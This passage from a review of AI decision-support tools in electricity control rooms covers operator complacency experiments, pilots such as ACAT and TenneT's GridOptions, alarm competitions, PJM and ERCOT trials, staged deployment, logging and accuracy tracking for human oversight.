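An earlier paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), helps explain when people stop checking. Twenty-four people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. They noticed 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people only had to supervise the automatic system, and they caught nearly all its failures. Constant reliability and competing tasks therefore both contribute to missed failures, and operators using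 a good forecasting tool in a busy control room would face both conditions.

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what the grid is doing and what will happen next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on how people lose this awareness. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system whose share of the work varied, and then the system failed. Those who had left the decisions to the system took longer to decide on their own. They had noticed individual facts about as well as the other participants, but understood less of what those facts meant together. A grid operator in the same position might read every line flow correctly without realising that the next outage would overload two of the lines.

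The percentages from these experiments may not apply to certified operators, who have years of practice on one grid. Experience might help them recognise an absurd recommendation, but it could also mean they have seen the same tool make many correct ones. People in the 1993 experiment checked least under that condition.

### A pilot with one participant

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a neural-network recommender in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. The tool, ACAT, suggests how to remove the violations that contingency analysis finds. Its developers generated many simulated grid conditions, ran contingency analysis on them, and trained the network on the results. When a new problem arises, an algorithm compares the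 grid's present condition with known stable ones and works out a series of steps to reach one of them. The neural network then checks whether those steps would cause further violations.

The pilot had one participant. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities. After a day of training on a 118-bus test grid, he solved seven problems with the tool and the same seven without it, on different days. He could test a plan in a power-flow program on one console before carrying it out on a second, which represented the real grid. The researchers recorded his times, his actions and his heart rhythm, and asked about his trust and workload after each trial.

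The table gives his times in seconds, using the first attempt without the tool. The last two columns show scores for the changes he made to the simulated real grid, and a lower score means less redispatch and switching.

| Problem | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Changes without ACAT | Changes with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
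| Line overloads (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Overload after a transformer loss (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after a line loss (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse after a transformer loss (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

He was slower with the tool on four problems and faster on three, but the differences between the two conditions were not statistically significant. The zero marks a problem he solved from memory. Memory makes all the times hard to interpret, because when he made a second attempt at three problems without the tool, familiarity alone cut his time by about 60 to 70 per cent.

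ACAT identified equipment by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation. He reported that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself. The tool also recommended load shedding too often and never suggested switching lines or starting an idle generator. He often disregarded its recommendations and found solutions that didn't require cutting off customers. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in the tool was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, about one point below his trust in the written procedures.

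This is the reverse of automation bias. He still preferred the procedures, even though he did better with the tool on two overload problems. On the overload after a transformer loss, he made about half as many changes with the tool as without it, but he had already seen the problem once, so practice may have helped. On the easy overload problem, he also made fewer changes with the tool, and practice can't explain that improvement because he used the tool first.

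The pilot was a usability study and did not test error detection. Wenskovitch and colleagues planted no errors and did not mark the recommendations as right or wrong, so they could not calculate what share of the wrong recommendations the participant rejected. An experienced engineer can also easily spot frequent load shedding as a fault, but a recommendation to redispatch the usual generator based on yesterday's line rating would look normal.

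One trial shows that the operator can also introduce an error. While working on the voltage collapse with ACAT available, he found a plan that removed every violation in the power-flow program. He then left out one step, switching a reactor (a device that lowers voltage), because he was confident that the rest would be enough. Violations remained on the simulated real grid, and they were larger than when he had worked without the tool. Running the power-flow program again on the shortened plan would have revealed the problem.

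### Training exercises at Pacific Northwest

The same laboratory has used its control room to train operators from four utilities. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes how a trainer interrupted the simulations to ask operators to state what had changed, explain the grid's present condition and most urgent problems, and predict what would happen later in the day. The trainer rated their answers from 1 to 5.

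These questions can reveal that an operator has lost situation awareness despite acting correctly, since an operator may approve the right remedy without knowing why it works. But the exercises tested how well operators understood the grid, not whether they could find errors in an AI tool's advice. Fallon also found that the ratings left out much of the operators' thinking, because the operators moved quickly from describing a problem to planning a response.

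A newer 12-hour course teaches critical thinking and records which displays operators open after an event, such as a generator trip. The researchers compare these displays with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = steps in both sequences / (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps).

Suppose the ideal response uses five displays, and an operator opens four of them plus an irrelevant one. The score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 67 per cent. A separate score measures whether the operator opened the four relevant displays in the right order. In tests of oversight, a record of the displays an operator opened could show whether they had checked the meter reading that contradicted a recommendation before approving it.

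PNNL also plans to teach AI literacy to people without a technical background. In one exercise, trainees sort and annotate a model's correct and incorrect classifications to learn where it tends to fail. Fallon describes the training design but does not report how well trainees then detect new errors.

### The TenneT and Delft study

Researchers in Europe have concentrated on how operators and AI should divide the work. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) held two sessions in the control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, which already uses an AI-based tool called GridOptions. Senior and regional operators described their reasoning aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended on how uncertain the forecast was and how much time they had. Operators have time to explore a day ahead, when the forecast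 is still uncertain. The problem is clear in real time, but they have little time to respond.

The researchers turned these observations into three patterns of cooperation:

1. **In real time**, the software reports an outage and a breach of limits. The operator tells it which region to work on and gives it less than five minutes. It returns options and the operator chooses one.
2. **Later the same day**, the operator fixes part of a plan, asks the software to improve the rest, and repeats this until there is a series of actions to take as the forecast firms up.
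3. **A day ahead**, the operator compares several forecasts, asks for a plan for each, and has the software test each plan against the other forecast.

The third pattern contains a check, because a plan that works only if one forecast is right will fail the cross-test. The first pattern offers much less protection, because the operator compares the software's options but no step calls for evidence from outside the software. If every option relies on the same wrong switch position, the operator cannot avoid the error by choosing among them.

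This design work did not test error detection. Control-room experts helped write the patterns, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the thesis behind the paper. Data scientists and lead engineers on the GridOptions project then judged whether the patterns were achievable and fitted TenneT's direction. Their approval is evidence that TenneT could build such an interface. Researchers would have to give operators some bad plans to find out whether it improves oversight.

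TenneT also belongs to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's progress report to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. The human evaluation covers workload, trust, usability and collaboration. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns. The progress report describes methods for testing people but gives no results from operators. Trust and usability scores would not show whether operators catch a tool's mistakes, because an operator can like and trust a tool while missing them.

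### Alarms when the model is unsure

If operators cannot check everything, software could alert them when a check is needed. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) built this idea into an international competition with 100 participants, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. The AI agents ran a simulated grid, one third of the 118-bus test system. When they had low confidence in their own actions, they had to raise an alarm and specify one of three regions.

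To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" that represented the operator. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted as useful only if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before the grid failed, with 35 minutes as the ideal. The organisers reasoned that an operator needs about that long to study a complex problem, and that a warning in the last 10 minutes comes too late.

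The best agent kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. It gave a useful alarm 20 to 45 minutes before five of the eight failures. In the other three, its last alarm came 10 minutes before the failure. The runner-up gave a useful alarm before four of its eight failures. Both agents were poor at identifying the region where the trouble would start.

The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day on average, which implies roughly 80 over about 130 simulated days. Most were therefore not followed by a failure within the hour. Some of these alarms may still have been reasonable, because the agent could have averted a failure after raising them. Even so, an operator would have received many alarms for each failure and might have started to ignore them.

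In further tests, Marot and colleagues found that alarms become harder to design as the agent improves. They tested a simple rule that raised an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. With an agent that took no action, the rule gave timely warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios, all of which ended in failure. With an agent that tried to solve problems, it succeeded in only 10, because it used up the attention budget on overloads that the agent then fixed, and the remaining failures had more complicated causes. Adding a simulation of further line losses raised the figures to 21 for the passive agent and 13 for the active one. Operators with a more capable assistant may therefore face fewer failures but get less warning of them.

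No person received any of these alarms, and the attention budget is a formula, so the competition could not test whether an operator would use the 35 minutes well. The design also makes errors of omission more likely if operators learn to treat silence as a sign that all is well. Even the winning agent failed to warn in time before three of eight failures. Low-confidence alarms also cannot catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. The alarms are a useful addition to routine contingency analysis but do not justify reducing it.

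The idea has continued beyond the competition. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) include an alarm function in the assistant for AINETUS, an open-source platform for testing AI on grids.

### Explanations, options and practice

AINETUS also offers explanations and estimates of uncertainty. LF Energy, an open-source organisation for the power industry, considers both essential for operators to understand and trust a recommendation. Greater trust is useful only if operators trust correct recommendations more than incorrect ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Participants judged texts and answered exam questions, so the result may not apply to grid operators, but it is a reason not to treat their acceptance of recommendations as evidence of success.

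An explanation helps most if it contains something the operator can check. An operator told that "Line A will carry 112 MW because line B is out of service" can calculate the flow and confirm the switch position, while "High probability of overload" includes no such details. In the ACAT pilot, better explanations alone would not have solved the problem, because the participant also objected to the quality of the advice.

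Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that software should present evidence for and against several options instead of giving the operator one recommendation to accept or reject. They expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the software, because the operator has to weigh the options. The argument is plausible when the options involve real trade-offs, such as cost against risk, but weaker when they all rest on the same wrong input, because the operator may take agreement among them as confirmation.

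Asking operators for their judgement before showing them the AI's is a way to counter anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. A utility that relies on user satisfaction surveys could therefore reject the safer interface.

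The main obstacle in a control room is time. In the ACAT pilot, first attempts without the tool took about five to ten minutes. Forming a complete plan before seeing the software's answer would use a third to two-thirds of the 15 minutes allowed for the most critical limits. A quicker version would ask the operator only for the expected result, such as which line will be the most heavily loaded after the switch. The operator could compare that with the software's answer and investigate if the two differed. Operators working a day ahead have time to form a full independent plan, at least in a sample of cases.

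*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested practice with planted errors on 24 participants, who managed a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more thoroughly, although they still did not check everything. This is the most direct support for any of the proposals. Grid operators already train on simulators, where a wrong recommendation does no harm. The planted errors need to vary, because if trainers always plant a wrong line rating, operators will learn to check line ratings and may overlook a wrong date.

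Operators also need to be able to solve the problem themselves, or they will have nothing to compare the advice with. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) warn that persuasive recommendations from an AI assistant could make operators lose their expertise, "with potentially catastrophic consequences when it fails". They recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. They base their argument on earlier research into automation and did not measure skill loss among grid operators.

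### Whether approval becomes routine clicking

The case against human approval starts with the time that checking takes. Suppose a tool makes 20 recommendations in a shift, one in 100 is wrong, and a proper check takes five minutes. An operator who checks everything spends 100 minutes a shift and finds, on average, one error every five shifts. A busy operator has good reason to check less, especially as the tool improves. Eventually the operator approves recommendations without reading them, and the approval step no longer catches errors.

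Defenders of human approval reply that this outcome depends on workload, time and the interface. The 1993 engine-monitoring experiments support them on workload, since people with no other task caught nearly all the failures. An interface that shows the proposed switch, the flows before and after, and the age of each measurement on one screen might shorten a five-minute check to one minute.

The ACAT participant didn't approve recommendations automatically, but his behavior is weak evidence for the defenders. He had known the tool for three days, distrusted it, and worked while researchers watched him and measured his heart rhythm. The objection concerns an operator who has seen the tool succeed for months and is using it alone at four in the morning. Only a long trial in which the tool occasionally makes errors could show how such an operator behaves.

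Until someone runs such a trial, it is reasonable to assume that operator approval gives some protection against obvious errors when there is time to check, and little against plausible errors in an emergency. A utility can therefore require approval for fewer decisions and allow more time for each. It can use software for simple comparisons, such as checking whether the simulated outages match those requested. In the Greek tests described earlier, software could have made this comparison before the request for a two-line study went forward with one line missing.

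### How to measure oversight

A test of oversight has to include wrong recommendations, and the researchers have to know which ones they are. The main measure is

share caught = wrong recommendations the operator rejects or corrects / wrong recommendations shown.

Experiments need to measure both the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject and the share of correct ones they reject, because an operator who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If an operator rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones, the operator lets through 20 wrong recommendations and blocks 95 correct ones.

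Approval rates cannot replace these measures. An operator who approves 95 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations may have rejected exactly the 50 wrong ones. Another who rejects 50 at random will have the same approval rate but catch only two or three errors.

Some experimental designs cannot measure whether operators correctly reject wrong AI advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in which 23 participants received AI suggestions while running a simulated process plant. The researchers treated the suggestions as optimal and scored participants partly by how closely they followed them. This is reasonable for studying how people use good advice, but a participant who rejected a wrong suggestion would have received a worse score.

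*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a better experimental design, which lets researchers compare performance, workload and trust when the AI is always right and when it is sometimes wrong. In one phase, the AI evaluated a proposed course of action correctly in every scenario. In the other, it was right in only 60 per cent of scenarios, failing under a specific condition that participants did not know about. However, an AI that is wrong four times out of ten may keep people more alert than a control-room tool that is wrong once in 100.

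Testing operators at realistic error rates takes many hours. The ACAT trials lasted about ten minutes each, so if one recommendation in 100 is wrong, an operator would see a wrong one about once every 17 hours. Giving 20 operators six wrong recommendations each would take 2,000 hours, or 100 hours per operator. The 120 results would not be independent, because some operators check more carefully than others. If the correlation between results from the same operator were 0.3, the 120 results would be equivalent to about 48 independent ones. If the operators caught 70 per cent of the errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from roughly 57 to 83 per cent.

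Utilities could spread this work over regular simulator training, planting a few errors in each session for a year or two. They could also raise the error rate to one in ten, which would cut the time needed by 90%, and treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

The rest of the test should resemble a normal shift, with certified operators handling the usual alarms, telephone calls and deadlines, including the 15-minute limit for the most serious problems. The AI should make some false recommendations and also miss some overloads, because a test without missed overloads would measure only whether operators follow bad advice. Operators should be able to find the evidence needed to detect each error on their displays or by telephone. Otherwise, any error they miss reflects a lack of information, and the remedy is a better data source rather than more training.

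A comparison group should work on the same problems without the AI. Suppose operators with the tool catch 70 per cent of its errors and leave violations in 4 per cent of cases. The tool improves safety if operators without it leave violations in 8 per cent of cases, but makes the grid less safe if they leave violations in only 2 per cent, even though operators with the tool catch most of its errors.

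## AI tools already in use: trials, records and surveys

Grid companies and laboratories have published accounts of the AI tools they have tried, and a few surveys and interviews cover what people in the industry think of these tools. These sources show how tools reach control rooms and why many projects stop before that, but they contain much less about how often the tools in use are wrong.

They also apply the word "use" loosely. A tool is in production when staff rely on it in their normal work. In a pilot, a limited group tries it, and the company can stop at any time without changing how it runs the grid. ERCOT, for example, lists market anomaly detection among the uses it has already deployed, but its detailed description lists the tool as still in development.

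### Releasing a tool in stages

A utility can limit the harm from an unproven tool by giving it influence gradually. The table sets out one version of this path.

| Stage | What to record | What should send the tool back |
|---|---|---|
| Back-test | Errors in peak hours, missed events and false alarms, with the same figures for the existing method | No clear improvement on the existing method |
| Shadow mode | Every live prediction, late or missing inputs, running time, and what happened afterwards | Clearly worse results than in the back-test, or inputs that often arrive too late |
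| Advice to a few operators | Which advice they accepted, changed or rejected, and why | Operators accept advice that later proves wrong, or the tool misses an event that the existing method caught |
| Advice to all operators | The same, broken down by shift and workload | Accuracy below the agreed level, a new model version, or nobody assigned to maintain the tool |
| Limited automation | Every action the tool takes and every time a person intervenes | Any action outside the permitted limits, or a failed handover to the operator |

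Shadow mode tests a tool under live-grid conditions that a back-test on tidy archives leaves out. A meter may stop reporting, the weather file may arrive late, or a substation may be in a configuration that the archive doesn't contain, and the tool still has to produce its forecast on time. Engineers store each forecast before they know the outcome. Control-room staff should not see the forecasts at this stage, because if they acted on a warning, engineers couldn't tell whether it was right.

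A shadow-mode trial during a quiet season provides little evidence about how well a tool predicts rare events. If four overloads occur and the tool predicts all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 53 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The trial still tests the data supply well, but evidence about rare events has to come mostly from past and simulated cases.

The existing method should keep running throughout so that operators can return to it. A new model version should go back to shadow mode even if it did better in the back-test, because it may depend on different inputs. Limited automation can begin with harmless actions, such as starting an extra contingency analysis. Later, the software might switch between grid configurations that engineers have already approved, and hand control to the operator whenever conditions fall outside the approved range.

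### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions, a well-documented tool at the Dutch transmission company TenneT, advises a few operators on changing how substations connect their lines. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a control room. Lines and transformers in a substation connect to conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically, so power takes different routes through the surrounding grid. This can relieve a congested line without the expense of redispatch, but there are far too many combinations of switch positions for operators to try by hand.

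Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where demand for solar connections had risen sharply. The full design works as follows:

1. The software takes the next day's power forecasts and uses the simplified DC calculation to estimate the flows for each permitted configuration in each hour, with the grid intact and after each contingency. It excludes configurations with more than three open couplers and those in which a single loss would cut off part of the grid.
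2. It keeps the configurations that stay within limits for many hours in a row, and combines them into plans for the whole day.
3. It selects about 20 to 30 plans that use different substations and strike different balances, for example between lower line loading and less switching.
4. It runs a full alternating-current contingency analysis of those plans in the commercial program that TenneT already uses in its operations.
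5. The operator compares the plans in a table, looks up the flows for particular hours and contingencies, opens a drawing of the switches, and decides.

None of these steps uses a model trained on past data. GridOptions is an optimiser, and its designers mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up. TenneT's experience is therefore better evidence about introducing a recommendation tool than about trusting a machine-learning forecast.

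The full calculation in step 4 can reject a plan that looked safe only because the DC model ignores voltage. But it uses the same forecasts and grid model as the earlier steps, so an error in the solar forecast will affect all of them. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data are usually flawed, and suggest re-evaluating the plans afterwards with real-time data.

A search can also miss good plans, and an operator looking at 25 options cannot tell that a better one is missing. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) tested this for another type of search, which improves plans by repeated variation and selection. They compared it with an exact method that finds every plan offering a best trade-off within fixed limits on switching. On data from a highly congested day on TenneT's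 grid, the exact method found plans with little switching and no calculated overloads that the other search had missed. It took under three minutes once the flows for each configuration were available. The researchers did not test GridOptions, but engineers could use the exact method to check any such tool. They caution that a plan without overloads in the DC calculation may still have problems with voltage, stability or protective relays.

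TenneT's first release of the tool was more cautious than the full design and checked the same shortlist of plans against each day's forecasts. Generating new plans every day could have kept operators waiting for the computation, and they would have had to understand unfamiliar plans each evening. Engineers instead searched for new plans offline, using historical days, and updated the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through the new plans with operators. Much of the human checking therefore happens when nobody is working against a deadline.

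In this early use, fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. A reduction of that size would bring a line at 108 per cent of its limit below 100, but would leave a line at 130 per cent overloaded. Viebahn and colleagues left the analysis of a large set of congested days for a separate article, so the range does not show how often a plan that worked on the forecast also worked on the day.

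### The survey of every GridOptions user

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered a questionnaire about trust. The researchers then chose three operators, two because they had done very well on the small tasks and one because he or she had done less well, and recorded what they did during broader tasks. Afterwards, these three rated the tool's usability and their workload.

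| Measure | Average score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. Every user took part, so the trust score cannot be the result of surveying only enthusiasts. However, it reflects the opinions of eight people in one company about a tool that their employer developed and helped to evaluate. The usability and workload scores come from three people, two of whom the researchers already knew were good at using the tool.

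The study could not show whether the operators would notice a bad plan, because they did not receive one. The researchers acknowledge this and propose testing it in further work. They also note that a more stressful situation might produce different results, which matters when interpreting the workload score of zero.

In the recordings, the operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the switches because they already knew which ones a plan would use. This saves time at little risk while the shortlist stays the same, but after a monthly update, an operator who skipped the drawing could miss that a familiar-looking plan now involved a different switch. The operator also chooses the day and version of the data at the start, which determines the data on every later screen. An operator who picked an old version would see complete and consistent results for the wrong forecast.

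### Why PJM stopped several projects

PJM Interconnection operates the grid in all or part of 13 American states and the District of Columbia. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) describe several of its AI trials, including some that failed, in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*. They do not list poor test accuracy among the reasons for stopping trials.

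One project aimed to forecast net interchange, the power flowing between PJM and its neighbours. A machine-learning model did exceptionally well on some of the connections, and PJM planned to put it into production. But the team were volunteers with other jobs, so nobody was available to evaluate and maintain the model, and PJM ended the project.

Another model looked for unusual changes in demand at individual points on the grid. It could show a storm moving across an area, but staff had no particular response to make, so PJM stopped that project too. Changes in market data broke the displays of a tool for spotting unusual bids in one of PJM's markets, and there were too few people to repair them. There was also no procedure for responding to an unusual bid.

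PJM also tested models for identifying which outage requests involved switching on new equipment. Staff do this by reading the requests, which is slow and prone to error. The best model balanced missed cases and false alarms reasonably well. But each company wrote its requests differently, and preparing the text took too much work, so PJM left the decision with people.

The trial closest to emergency operation concerned load shedding. During the Ohio windstorm of June 2022, the grid operator PJM faced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several limits at once, but its tools and procedures were designed mainly for one contingency and one limit. Researchers developed a method that calculates how much demand to disconnect to satisfy all the limits together, and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to switch off. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded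 in an internal discussion that an operator would still need to verify any such plan before sending it to a transmission company.

These cases suggest deciding who will maintain a tool, and what people will do differently because of its output, before it leaves the back-test stage. A model can be accurate for years without preventing an overload if its output doesn't change what anyone does.

### ERCOT and eGridGPT

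The two forecasting tools at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, are in production. Staff view the forecasts of battery charge and flexible demand in an internal web tool, which updates them every hour and also shows forecasts for each battery. They use it to find and analyse problems in the market. A wrong forecast could mislead them, but it does not directly operate any equipment on the grid.

ERCOT found that most price anomalies came from faulty data entering the program that dispatches power stations. Its current detection rules can miss some problems for more than six months, and a model trained on data from those months would learn to treat the faults as normal. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning detector that has found causes faster in early results.

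The US national laboratory in Colorado is working on a language-model assistant called eGridGPT. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a concept in which the assistant reads procedures and suggests actions, a digital twin simulates them, and the operator decides. The concept leaves the final decision to a person because the assistant cannot be legally accountable.

Their only test was much narrower. Utilities often give the same equipment different names in their real-time and planning models, and the researchers had a language model match the names. They then simulated a disturbance with the converted model and with the original real-time case. The two simulations agreed closely on the flow on a major transmission path and the frequency at one point on the grid. This is a useful check on the conversion as a whole, but the language model could swap two smaller pieces of equipment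 without visibly changing either result. The test also provides no evidence about the assistant's advice to operators.

By June 2026, the work included an alarm tool called SEA-IT. Choi (2026) presented it in *Control Room of the Future* on behalf of the laboratory, now named the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The tool runs on local computers, which suits utilities that keep control-room data out of the cloud. Choi shows a dashboard but reports no test results and names no utility that uses the tool. A suitable test would replay the alarms from past disturbances and count how often the tool hid an alarm that operators needed or ranked it too low.

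The table shows the status of these tools at the date of each account.

| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, TenneT | Recommends substation configurations | In use by eight operators, 2025 |
| Battery and flexible-demand forecasts, ERCOT | Supports market analysis | In production, 2025 |
| Price-anomaly detector, ERCOT | Finds faulty data behind unusual prices | In development, 2025 |
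| Interchange forecast, PJM | Predicts power exchanged with neighbours | Tested, then dropped |
| Load-shedding planner, PJM | Suggests which circuits to disconnect | Tested offline, 2024 |
| SEA-IT, National Laboratory of the Rockies | Helps with control-room alarms | Presented without test results, 2026 |

None of them switches grid equipment by itself, so they provide no evidence about the limited-automation stage.

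### What surveys and interviews add

A survey of AI use can mislead if few people reply. In an invented example, 50 people answer and 20 per cent report using AI to predict equipment failures. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 11 to 33 per cent. People interested in AI may also be more likely to reply. Asking respondents whether they would recognise a bad answer from a tool would measure only their confidence, which might be mistaken.

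Survey questions about AI use need to distinguish interest in a tool from actual use. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) sorts answers for each application into low priority, high priority and already in use. Separating pilots from production use would also help, because pilots can last for years. In *Why can't utilities innovate?*, an interview with Quinn Nakayama of the Californian utility PG&E and Hanna Grene of Microsoft, Roberts (2026) writes that every utility wants to be third in line to try a new technology. Many tools therefore remain in what he calls "pilot purgatory".

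Asking operators about specific recommendations produces more useful answers than asking whether they trust AI. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed proposed grid configurations to staff at European transmission companies and asked whether they would switch to them, and if not, why not. They turned the answers into rules for the software, such as avoiding new overloads elsewhere, limiting the number of switching actions, and coordinating with neighbouring grids. The German research project *InnOpTEM* concluded that operators would still have to check its proposed configurations extensively, with checks covering busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power shifting into lower-voltage grids.

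For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about software engineering in March and April 2026. The interviews are weak evidence about control rooms because of that subject and because only one interviewee worked for a renewable-energy provider. The staged path does fit the paper's main hypothesis, which is that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match its means of checking the AI, including the ability to trace what the AI did.

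An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, published in October 2026, and not a measured share of utilities. An audit could provide firmer evidence. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators launched one on 17 September 2026, covering AI use by gas, water and electric utilities.

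### What a usable log contains

A log should let an engineer who was not there establish what the tool received, what it produced and what the operator did. Saving the model alone is not enough. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies, and because the model may give different results from one run to the next.

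| What to store | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the tool received them, with times and quality flags | Whether a reading was wrong, old or missing |
| Model version, settings and alarm thresholds | Whether the tool had changed since an earlier event |
| Grid layout, equipment ratings and contingency list | Whether the tool was working on the right grid |
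| The output as it appeared on the screen | Whether the display left out something important |
| Results of any power-flow check | Whether the check ran, and on which case |
| The operator's decision, its time and the reason | Whether the operator had time to check, and what he or she relied on |
| The later outcome, or a recalculation of it | Whether the prediction was right |

Suppose a tool predicts that losing one line would put 96 MW on another. The second line can carry 100 MW, but someone has entered its rating as 80 MW, so the tool reports a loading of 120 per cent and the operator redispatches generation. A colleague later corrects the rating. A week after the redispatch, an engineer investigating it runs the tool again for the same hour, gets 96 per cent, and cannot explain the alarm. If the log contains the original rating, the engineer can quickly find the cause.

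Limited storage is rarely a good reason to omit the inputs. A utility that saves 10,000 readings every five minutes, at 16 bytes each, needs about 17 gigabytes a year. The operator's time is more limited, but a short menu of reasons for rejecting advice, with room for a comment, is quick to use. If there is an emergency, the operator can fill it in afterwards.

For a language model, the log should also include the full request, the documents the model retrieved and every call it made to other software. Engineers should save the original answer, because the same request may produce a different one later. It is harder to establish why a tool gave an answer. For a forecasting model, engineers can change one stored input at a time and see which change removes the alarm. A language model's written explanation is weaker evidence, because it is another output of the model and may not describe how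 the model reached its original answer.

### Tracking accuracy in live use

Demand forecasts are the easiest to track because actual demand is known within hours or days. Engineers can compare each forecast with measured demand and with the older method's forecast, keeping separate totals for peak hours and for forecasts that were too low.

Engineers also need a rule for when to act. Suppose a tool issues a 90 per cent interval for each day's peak, and engineers review it every 30 days, expecting three misses. If the days were independent, seven or more misses would occur by chance in only about 3 per cent of reviews, so seven is a reasonable trigger for returning the tool to shadow mode. But if coverage had slipped to 80 per cent, only about 39 per cent of reviews would have seven or more misses, so the engineers would take two or three months, on average, to notice.

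A sudden change is easier to detect. Walter and colleagues report that weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4 per cent on average between March and May 2020, during the COVID-19 restrictions. A model that kept predicting the earlier level would have overestimated demand by nearly 12 per cent. It would probably have missed its interval every day and reached the trigger in a week. Gradual decline is harder to detect, and Walter and colleagues say it can be difficult to identify when to retrain a model or switch to a backup.

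Predicted overloads after a contingency usually have to be checked by calculation, because the contingency seldom happens. Engineers can run contingency analysis on the measured condition of the grid at the forecast hour and compare the resulting overloads with the predicted ones. They should do this for every hour, because checking only the hours with warnings would reveal false alarms but not missed events. If the operator changed the grid in response to a warning, the engineers also need to recalculate the flows without that change. The same calculation shows whether a rejected plan from a tool like GridOptions would have worked.

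Walter and colleagues point out that dashboards and alarms about falling accuracy help only if staff are available to respond. Someone needs the authority to switch the tool off at any hour, including at night, and the backup has to be ready. A utility can test both by returning to the older method for a few ordinary shifts each year.

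## Blackout reviews: overloads that were not predicted or not seen

The records of tools in everyday use contain few serious failures, but after a large blackout, official investigators reconstruct what the software calculated, what operators saw and what they did, sometimes to the second. The four cases below involved conventional prediction software, such as state estimators and contingency analysis. They show how people and predictive tools fail together, but they are not evidence about AI's accuracy.

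A prediction helps to prevent an overload only if six links hold:

1. Input data: the measurements, switch positions and equipment limits are correct and up to date.
2. Model: the software represents the equipment and the physics that matter.
3. List of cases: the software calculates the contingency that is about to happen.
4. Display: the result reaches a screen or sets off an alarm.
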